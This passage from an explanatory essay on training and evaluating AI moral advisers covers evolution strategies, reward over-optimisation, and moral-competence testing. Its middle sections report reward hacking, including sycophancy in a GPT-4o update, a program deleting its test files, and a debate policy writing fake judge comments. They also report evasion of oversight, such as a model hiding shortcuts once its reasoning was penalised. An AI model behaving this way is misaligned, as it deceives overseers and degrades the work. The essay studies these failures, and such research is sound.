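(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(bᵀx)

The processor can compute Wx for all the copies together because they share the same W, and the second term takes very little computation. With many copies, this made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES, and up to 91% as fast as simply running the model. The combined update can be more complex than any single copy's perturbation because it adds up the perturbations of many copies.

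Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on Countdown, with the same hardware and time for both. EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO reached 23%. But the model was an RWKV, a design that needs unusually little memory for each text it writes, so EGGROLL could produce 1,024 answers at once on each processor, compared with 64 for GRPO. The two methods performed about equally on Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design.

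Because each copy uses few computing resources, populations can also be very large. The team trained a small language model from scratch with 1,048,576 copies per step. It predicted text better than a model trained with gradients on the same amount of data per step, but training it took about 180 times as many processor hours.

EGGROLL normally tests each perturbation twice, once added and once subtracted, so that anything affecting both scores equally, such as an easy batch of questions, cancels out. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, September 2026) proposed LOO-ROLL, which tests each perturbation once and compares its score with the average score of the other copies. In the four-copy example above, the first copy scored 0.8 and the others averaged 0.533, so its advantage is 0.267.

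Each step then takes about half as many tests. In 29 hours of training a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, LOO-ROLL completed about 523 updates and EGGROLL completed 200. Accuracy on the MATH-500 problems was 52.8% with LOO-ROLL and 44.7% with EGGROLL. On school mathematics, a model with eight billion parameters reached 80.0% with LOO-ROLL and 65.9% with EGGROLL in equal time. When both methods had the same number of tests instead of the same time, their accuracy barely differed, so the gain came from making more updates in the same time. Kaya and Hashemi did not compare LOO-ROLL with GRPO. More updates also mean a longer random walk, and if the noise per step is the same, 523 steps would carry a model about 1.6 times as far as 200.

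### From puzzles to preferences

Almost all of these comparisons use tasks with answers that a program can check, but *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) also tested human preferences. ESSA first trains adapters by supervised learning, then uses an evolution strategy to adjust only the numbers that set how strongly each pattern in the adapters acts. For a model with seven billion parameters, there are about 1,800 of these numbers. On two datasets of human preferences between answers, ESSA matched or beat a version of GRPO that also trained only adapters.

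As in EvoPref, the scores came from reward models that others had fitted to human judgements, so the result shows how well ES can raise such a score. Limiting the search to so few numbers also lowers performance on some tasks. On IFEval, ESSA reached 55.5%, compared with 69.2% for GRPO with all parameters, though the two were nearly equal on school mathematics.

ES may have an advantage when a reward depends on several answers together, because it scores a whole copy of the model rather than a single answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to train a model on how its answer to a question relates to its separate reply about whether it knows the answer. An engineer could similarly score a moral adviser on whether it gives similar verdicts in similar cases. A copy that contradicted itself, as Delphi did, would lose points even if nobody had decided which verdict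 was right.

Switching from RL to ES does not restore a minority view when the reward model favours the majority's. Suppose an engineer uses ES to train the hospital adviser on the ten ethicists' reward model, which scores draft A, respecting the refusal, above draft B, giving the transfusion. If each copy of the model writes only its most probable draft, its score depends entirely on which draft that is. Once nearly all the copies rank A first, making A more probable barely changes their scores, so ES does little to push A's probability towards certainty, whereas RLHF with a weak KL penalty does push it there. But a hospital that also uses only the model's most probable draft would still receive A every time, and never B, which three of the ethicists prefer.

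## What goes wrong when a substitute for the right answer is optimised?

Every training signal described so far is a substitute for something harder to measure. A reward model stands in for people's judgements, and a fitness function stands in for how well an adviser would do in a real hospital. According to Goodhart's law, such a substitute becomes less reliable once somebody tries to maximise it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

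A draft can get a high score because it is good or because the score is wrong in its favour. Anyone who keeps only the highest-scoring drafts therefore selects for scoring errors as well as quality.

### Picking the best of many drafts

Suppose the hospital adviser writes n drafts and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the draft's true quality plus an error. The two are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao and colleagues show that under these assumptions a draft with score s has an expected true quality of

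s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

which here is half the score. The best of four drafts scores 1.46 on average but is really worth 0.73. The best of 1,000 scores 4.58 and is worth 2.29. The score exaggerates more and more, but the chosen draft still gets better.

Quality falls only if the errors are worse than this. Suppose one draft in 200 falsely states that the ethics committee has already approved the advice. The reward model was not trained on any such drafts and scores them above all the others, although their true quality is −1.

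| Drafts to choose from | True quality of the winner, ordinary errors only | Chance that a false draft wins | True quality of the winner, with false drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 2% | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 8% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 39% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 99% | −0.98 |

Choosing the top scorer from 16 drafts works well, but choosing it from 1,000 works very badly. The winner's score rises all the way down the table, so an engineer who watches only the score will not notice when adding more drafts starts to make the result worse. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search run the same risk because they also favour whatever scores well.

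### True quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

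With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α measures the early gains and β measures how quickly errors reduce them. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where optimisation has produced no net gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

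Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods like DPO when GPT-4 judges the quality of answers. Answer length is a well-known loophole, but correcting for it did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how much the amount of human data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly like

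√min(ln M, K)

So once K passes ln M, give or take a constant, further optimisation brings no gain and risks over-optimisation. The rule fitted their experiments very well, although a 70-billion-parameter model again took the place of people. It also implies that going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by only about 11%. Ten ethicists making 100 comparisons each could in theory reach about three quarters of the ceiling for 300,000, but Gao and colleagues' reward models had learned almost nothing from so few.

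### Training on approval

A reward can accurately measure people's reactions and still teach a model the wrong behaviour, because people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

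The tests before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but their approval could hardly have revealed the sycophancy, since approval was part of what the training had maximised. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

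Sycophancy persists in some conversations. A 2026 Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These two subjects were exceptions to the general pattern. Users often have strong feelings about them, and a model has few facts to set against those feelings. The same is true when a patient refuses blood for religious reasons.

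A surgeon might ask the hospital adviser, "Surely we have to save her?", and the patient's sister might ask, "Surely nobody may touch her?" A sycophantic adviser would agree with both and get a thumbs-up from each. An engineer can easily test for this failure, without knowing which advice is right, by submitting the same case with different opinions attached and checking whether the advice changes.

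### Loopholes in fitness functions

Some of the oldest and strangest examples come from evolutionary search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects them from the researchers involved.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. Their fitness was their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims was hoping for legs or snake-like movements, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over, because a tall creature moves fast as it falls. He prevented this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

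Another team evolved repairs for faulty software. A program's fitness depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the team had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the files, which left the test with nothing to compare, so it gave full marks to that program and all its competitors.

The third case is more worrying because the test itself shaped what evolved. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs resemble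 those of the normal environment. The organisms that spread next used their speed-raising tricks only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. The test favoured organisms that hid their speed by removing every one that revealed it there, so this behaviour could evolve without any intention to deceive.

Lehman and colleagues point out that fitness functions often leave out what experts know but never think to write down. If a simulated hospital's fitness function penalised deaths on its wards, it could favour an adviser that discharges dying patients. Two doctors who disagree about whether to respect a patient's refusal of a transfusion would both be appalled by this, but perhaps neither would think to forbid it in advance.

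### The penalty that reached the reasoning

An obvious response to shortcuts is to penalise them. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which such a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model discussed shortcuts openly much less often, and terms related to hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

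If the signs of hacking track the number of shortcuts, the model ended up taking about four times as many silent shortcuts as before (1.26 × 36.4 = 45.9, compared with 11.2). In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the amount of discussion stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the change. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Mentioning a shortcut had been a good sign that the model was taking one, but training against the mentions was much more effective at removing them than at removing the shortcuts.

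Cheating may be declining overall. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. But Google's run is a reason to check whether such a result comes from examining what the models did or only what they wrote about it.

### Penalties, more judges and fresh data

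The KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to the starting model, did little good in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. They caution that other settings might give a different result. Stopping early takes no extra computation, but engineers normally cannot see when the gold score peaks, so they don't know when to stop.

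*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the starting model produces one nonsense answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1,000. Raising that answer's probability to 1% adds 10 to the average reward, even if the other 99% of answers do not improve, and increases the KL divergence by only about 0.08. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that those of future reward sources may not be.

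Engineers can also combine several reward models, known as an ensemble, so that a bad draft wins only if more than one model overrates it. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between the models. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, and half of that variance is common to all of them. Averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 0.6. In the earlier example, true quality would then account for 62.5% of the winner's score instead of 50%. Even an unlimited number of models could not raise this share above 67%.

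Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found much the same in practice. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, but some kinds of hacking survived because every member made similar mistakes. Pretraining each member separately worked better than training several versions of one pretrained model, but it takes far more computing power. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that combining the scores cautiously can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when labels are noisy.

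Caution can lead to evasive advice on disputed questions. If the hospital trained one reward model per ethicist and used the lowest score, any draft that one ethicist disliked would score badly. Neither respecting the refusal nor transfusing would score well, so the adviser would probably learn to avoid the choice, for example by recommending another meeting.

Collecting fresh human comparisons during training is the most direct remedy, because people can mark down a new trick as soon as it appears. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the gold score. Each doubling of the rounds would therefore add about 0.69βd and require twice as many batches of labels. This estimate is an extrapolation from their formula, and the extra rounds do not address ordinary random error.

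Fresh data also cannot correct flaws in the judgement of the people who supply it. The thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o flatter its users came from real users. Those ratings could correct a reward model that inaccurately predicted what users liked, but they could not correct the flattery, because users liked it.

### Letting a critic argue back

Debate gives a weak judge some help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested it on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training, and the policy was a larger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

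In the ordinary version, the policy writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether its final answer is correct. The reward is the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same policy also acts as a critic that reads the solution and writes a short objection before the vote. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

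Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate made a more useful difference after the peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the policy began adding comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, so an engineer without correct answers would not have needed to guess when to stop training.

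In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because only attacks earned a reward. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations and errors. Adding a round in which the solver could reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

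Debate also needed more training steps than the ordinary method, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver. Two alternatives that needed less compute did worse than the ordinary method. Asking for numbered steps lowered accuracy, and showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. This is some evidence against the hope that comparisons are a safer signal than scores.

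Kenton and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for value judgements, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. In the transfusion case, for example, a critic can truthfully object that the patient will die if the hospital follows draft A, and that the hospital will violate her body if it follows draft B. Neither objection exposes an error, so the verdict depends on how the judge weighs them. A critic could still help by pointing out that a draft misquotes the patient's notes.

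### Hacking when there is no trusted answer

Researchers usually detect hacking by comparing the score with something they trust more. Gao and colleagues used their gold model, Kenton and colleagues used an answer key, and Sims could see his creatures falling over. In self-training on mathematics problems, researchers detected the collapse by using correct answers they had held back.

The hospital has nothing of the kind. Suppose its adviser's reward rises during training, and the share of drafts that respect competent refusals rises from 70% to 98%. The seven ethicists may think the adviser has improved, while the other three may think it has exploited a reward model dominated by their colleagues' votes. Both groups are looking at the same drafts, and measuring them further would not settle the disagreement.

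Even so, the two sides would agree about many failures.

| What the trained adviser does | A doctor who would respect the refusal | A doctor who would transfuse |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a statement by the patient | Failure | Failure |
| Claims approval from a committee that never met | Failure | Failure |
| Changes its advice to match the questioner's opinion | Failure | Failure |
| Accepts almost every refusal after a short check of competence | Acceptable | Failure |
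| Demands so much proof of competence that few refusals count | Failure | Acceptable |

The first three can serve as warnings. Before training, ethicists from both sides could agree on a list of such faults, then count them in sampled drafts as training goes on. If the faults become more common while the reward rises, the training has gone too far, whichever side is right about the transfusion. The list will miss faults nobody imagined, so people also have to read drafts without it and take vague unease seriously, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o.

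The last two rows need a decision. The hospital could fix the standard of competence in advance and check whether the adviser drifts from it. Any drift would then be a failure by the hospital's standard, though the doctor whose preferred standard was rejected might welcome it. The adviser's written reasoning could help explain the drift, for example by showing whether the adviser's doubt about a patient's competence was based on her medical notes or only on her refusal. If an engineer penalised suspicious reasoning, the written reasoning might soon stop being informative, leaving only the notes and the verdict as evidence.

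## How can a trained model be judged without correct answers?

Engineers usually test a trained model on labelled cases kept out of its training data. When people dispute the labels, the score only measures agreement with whoever labelled the test, as METHAD's score did.

Suppose two ethicists label the same 100 cases in which a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. One labels every case "respect the refusal", and the other labels every case "treat". A hospital's advisory model that recommends respecting 95 of the refusals is 95% accurate by the first ethicist's labels and 5% accurate by the second's.

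Meier and colleagues describe MedEthEx, a 2006 program that advised staff on whether to accept or challenge a competent patient's refusal of beneficial treatment. One ethicist trained it by rating how strongly four moral duties applied to each possible response and choosing the right one. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated its trainer's advice.

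In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that most tests of models' moral abilities still rely on a "ground truth". They would rather test whether a model's answers are reasonable and consistent.

### Changing one fact at a time

An engineer can check whether an adviser's verdicts depend on the right facts without knowing which verdicts are right. For example, the advice should stay the same if a patient refuses a blood transfusion on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, but it should probably change if she was delirious when she refused.

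An adviser has to pass both kinds of test. An adviser that always recommends transfusion scores 100% on irrelevant changes, because its advice never changes, and 0% on relevant ones. An adviser that flips a coin scores about 50% on each. Both have a combined score of about 100%, so an adviser must score well above that to show that it can tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

In a 2026 *Nature* roadmap for testing moral competence, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities recommended varying cases like this. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes the paper with help from co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. Moral performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the distinction comes from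 the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it.

Ordinary tests can't distinguish between the two, because language models were trained on most published dilemmas and the commentary on them. The roadmap therefore calls for testing models on unfamiliar cases, each presented in several wordings and formats. In one experiment it cites, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

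*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It added morally irrelevant noise to cases and had eight models list the relevant features. The noise significantly changed how many features the models listed but hardly changed the content of the lists. But a model could list the same features twice and still reverse its verdict, so engineers need to test verdicts as well. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did this by swapping the order of the options. People's answers are not perfectly consistent either, as Boerstler and colleagues found when they repeated questions about kidney patients.

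Someone still has to decide which facts are relevant. A doctor who would transfuse any dying patient doesn't think delirium should change the advice, and people may disagree about whether it matters that the patient has small children. The hospital could start by changing facts that both sides consider relevant, such as whether blood would help her.

### Noticing what matters

An adviser can't weigh a consideration it has overlooked. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from six language models with answers from lay people. Hundreds of online raters saw two answers at a time and judged which was better at identifying the morally important features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and spotting missing information.

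One experiment used 12 published dilemmas, already stripped of most irrelevant detail. The other used 12 new cases with the important facts scattered among irrelevant details, and also included answers from professional philosophers. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the raters' choices. The table converts the scores for identifying important features into the probability that a rater would prefer an answer to the lay person's.

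| Source of the answer | Published cases | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Professional philosophers | Not included | No significant difference |

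Three models thus did worse than lay people once they had to find the important facts themselves. The gaps are modest, though, and the comparison slightly favored the lay people, because the researchers chose the best of several lay answers to each case but used each model's first answer.

These models are also old now. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that such studies overstate the problem because open-ended questions don't show everything a model can do. When newer models wrote rubrics for moral cases, they covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in human-written rubrics. In that respect, their competence may exceed their performance, which is the opposite of the concern raised in the roadmap.

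A hospital would still care more about the answers. If a patient's notes mention once, between entries about her meals and her visitors, that she would accept plasma, an adviser that could have listed this fact but left it out has given a bad answer.

### How reliable are the judges?

In the experiment with cluttered cases, an average of 73% of raters sided with the majority on each comparison. That is only nine percentage points above the 64% expected if all eight raters had chosen at random.

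The philosophers' answers did not score higher than the lay people's on any of the five questions. Either the philosophers were no better at the task, or lay raters could not tell that they were better.

Other evidence suggests that moral expertise offers limited protection against irrelevant influences. In-Mind's *Never fear, a moral expert is here* describes a study of 17 dilemmas in which the order of presentation influenced 324 philosophers, including many ethicists, as well as other academics and the public. In an experiment described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)*, the framing of a scenario shifted the judgements of both moral philosophers and lay people. The shift was slightly larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. So a panel of ethicists could fail the same consistency test as the adviser it is grading. Giving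 each ethicist the answers in a different random order would at least stop the order from favouring one answer.

Language models can judge far more answers than people can. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) used language models to score how well nine models defended their verdicts on 200 highly ambiguous dilemmas. As in *MoReBench*, a model did not have to reach any particular verdict to score well.

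A judge model first identifies the type of argument, usually from a list of 13 that includes appeals to consequences, analogies and established rules. Each type comes with critical questions. The judge adapts these to the case, and the tested model must answer them. Two judges then score whether the claims are believable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient reason to accept it.

Suppose the hospital adviser argues for respecting the patient's refusal because she values control over her body. It would have to explain why no other value outweighs this one and say whether another action would serve her better. An adviser that recommended a transfusion to save her life would have to answer similar questions and could score just as well.

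The nine models' defenses scored well above the minimum on every criterion. Those that failed mostly gave too little support for the conclusion, and failure was associated with hedging, not with the length of the argument.

The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people decided the remaining cases. If failures were rare, much of this agreement could be due to chance. Two judges who each independently failed one defence in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. Both judges were among the nine models tested, so they may have favoured arguments in their own style.

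*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes a complementary test that checks whether a model's choices, rather than its arguments, meet structural conditions. The test needs no human baseline and can be applied before anyone decides which values the model should have.

### Blind comparisons with people

In 2000, the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version of the Turing test. A machine passes if people can't tell its moral remarks from a person's. In a comparative version, it passes if people rate its remarks at least as highly as a person's.

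Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried a form of both tests with GPT-4. They asked 68 university students why each of ten acts was or was not wrong, and kept the best answers. They paired each one with GPT-4's first answer to the same question and showed the pairs to 286 American adults, who did not know that a computer had written half of the answers.

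The typical participant chose the computer's passage as more intelligent in three more pairs than the student's, and agreed with it in two more. Neither was rated more compassionate overall. Once told that each pair contained a chatbot's answer, 80.1% of participants identified it correctly more than half of the time. GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, and it may have failed partly because its answers seemed better.

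Style may explain much of this. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. Word choice was mentioned as a clue by 70% of participants, and length by the same share. The title of a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. The acts also left little room for moral disagreement. Five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and the others included armed robbery and shooting a dog.

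A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues used harder questions and compared GPT-4o's advice with that of a professional, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, which covered an early version of the study, 900 online evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

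GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. To rule this out, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. The study also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to reduce the effect of style. The raters included scholars and clergy as well as business students and lay people.

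Raters who saw both answers without knowing who had written them chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The scholars and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these choices, so experts' true preference for GPT-4's advice could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

In a larger experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied how much participants knew.

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
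|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% is hard to interpret because the question changed too. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would rather ask, while the other two groups said which answer was more useful. Those two groups read the same texts, so the difference of about seven percentage points between them comes from the source label, which means that perceived quality depends partly on who people think is giving the advice.

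In four of the dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after reading its advice. In those cases, Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. A surgeon with a bleeding patient would probably also prefer a clear answer.

Ratings like these are good evidence that people find a model's advice useful, but much weaker evidence that the advice is right, because the raters had nothing to check it against. A doctor who wants to transfuse may rate a draft more highly because it recommends transfusion. Persuasive writing makes this worse. Henselmans and colleagues cite studies in which the strongest models were more persuasive than expert human debaters, so people may find it hard to spot these models' bad arguments.

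### Whose answers does it match?

Researchers can also measure whose opinions a model's answers resemble. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave language models dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine website and compared their choices with people's. The comparison uses a measure of how much a characteristic changes a character's chance of being spared. A value of 0.4 means that, when two groups differ in that characteristic, the favoured one is spared about 70% of the time and the other about 30%. The table converts some of the results to percentages like these.

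| Group spared | People | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding people over lawbreakers | 70% | 90% |
| Humans over pets | 80% | 95% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 55% | More than 75% |
| Younger people over older people | 75% | 60% |

In three of the four rows, the models exaggerate the preference of the human majority, as training with a weak KL penalty tends to make them do. But they lean towards the young less than people do, so the weak penalty can't be the whole explanation.

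A model's average resemblance to people also doesn't show which people it resembles. The invented adviser that respects 95% of competent refusals is 25 percentage points away from the ten ethicists, 70% of whom would respect the refusal, and 48 points away from the Lithuanian physicians. A hospital could use such figures to tell patients whose views its adviser resembles.

According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap suggests a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so the roadmap doesn't treat a clever test as a solution to this problem.

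### METHAD and the chatbots

Meier compares METHAD with chatbots such as ChatGPT. An overall score would mean little because the two take different inputs and give different outputs.

| | METHAD | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Up to 20 values, such as the patient's age and the expected gain in life expectancy | A description in ordinary language |
| Output | A number from 0 (against treatment) to 1 (in favour) | Text, often without a definite recommendation |
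| Explanation | Readable weights but no written reasons | Written reasons that may not have produced the answer |

Their mistakes also differ, though both had trouble with patients who refuse treatment. In 2023, Rahimzadeh and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean, although a complication endangers her and her baby. ChatGPT discussed the four principles of medical ethics but did not recommend a decision. Meier found that ChatGPT repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that it makes no ethical difference whether overriding her refusal would protect only her or also her baby.

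Meier thinks the difference is crucial because protecting the baby may justify overriding a refusal, while protecting the patient from her own choice does not. English courts have held that a competent woman can refuse a caesarean even if her baby may die. But an adviser still has to recognise whether a refusal of blood affects only the patient or also a baby before it can decide how much the baby's interests count.

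When METHAD made early mistakes about competent patients who refused treatment, its makers traced them to a shortage of suitable training cases and added more. A hospital that found ChatGPT's mistake could rewrite its question, but it would have no comparable way to find the cause. Meier also warns that a chatbot's successors may not share its weaknesses, and the ChatGPT test is now three years old.

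### Contesting the advice

METHAD's nodes stand for things that people can name, so anyone who inspects the network can check that the link to a patient's autonomy from her capacity to consent is positive, and see how strong it is. A patient or doctor can then challenge a specific link or its strength.

A much simpler adviser for patients who refuse treatment could calculate σ(2 × benefit − 4 × capacity), where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, and recommend treatment if the result is above 0.5. Suppose a doctor considering a transfusion enters a benefit of 1 and rates the patient's capacity at 0.4. The result is σ(0.4), or 0.60, so the adviser recommends the transfusion. The patient's sister can see that any capacity above 0.5 would have reversed the advice, and she can demand a second assessment. If a new doctor rates the patient's capacity at 0.9, the result falls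 to 0.17. The sister could also accept the original rating and argue that the weight of 4 on capacity is too small, or that the formula leaves out something important.

METHAD is harder to read than this because it has many more links. Readable weights also show how much a refusal counts without showing that it should count that much. It does so because of the cases and labels that METHAD's makers chose.

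A chatbot's written reasons are easier to argue with, but they may not be what produced its advice. Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning that models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. For every model they could check, the main type of argument differed between the two in at least 20% of dilemmas. The justifications may still have been sincere, since a verdict can have several good reasons. The comparison was limited for some models because two companies supplied only summaries of the reasoning and a third encrypted it.

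The consistency tests can partly substitute for readable weights. Suppose a chatbot recommends a transfusion, and its stated reason is doubt about the patient's competence. Her doctor can enter the same notes again, adding a clear finding that she is competent. If the advice stays the same, the doubt probably did not determine it.

### Can a fair process justify the decision?

People who can't agree on an answer may still agree on a fair way to reach one. Philosophers including Rawls and Jürgen Habermas have argued that rules and institutions are legitimate if they can be justified to the people who live under them. Henselmans and colleagues describe recent proposals to apply this idea to AI. In one of them, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling call for principles that come from fair processes and that people can defend in public.

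Habermas thought that a justification should be addressed to the people affected, who must be able to object. Some AI researchers suggest having a model predict those objections in advance. But Habermas wanted a real discussion, and Henselmans and colleagues note that models still simulate such discussions poorly. Hospital staff, for example, could usually ask the patient directly instead of asking a model what the patient would say.

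Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed a practical version for health care, called accountability for reasonableness. Decision-makers must publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, allow appeals, and make sure somebody enforces these rules. A hospital could apply this to its adviser by publishing who supplied the training signal, involving patients in setting the standard of competence, and letting a patient appeal before anyone acts on the advice.

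But a fair process can still reach a bad decision. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls contrasts fair gambling with a criminal trial. If the bets are fair, the result is fair whoever wins, because there is no separate standard for who ought to win. In a trial, the correct verdict depends on whether the defendant committed the crime, and even a fair trial can convict an innocent person.

A moral realist would probably say that the transfusion case resembles the trial. But an anti-realist can also object to the result of a fair process. Suppose a committee that includes patients hears the woman out, publishes its reasons and votes six to five to transfuse her, and the hospital then does so against her will.

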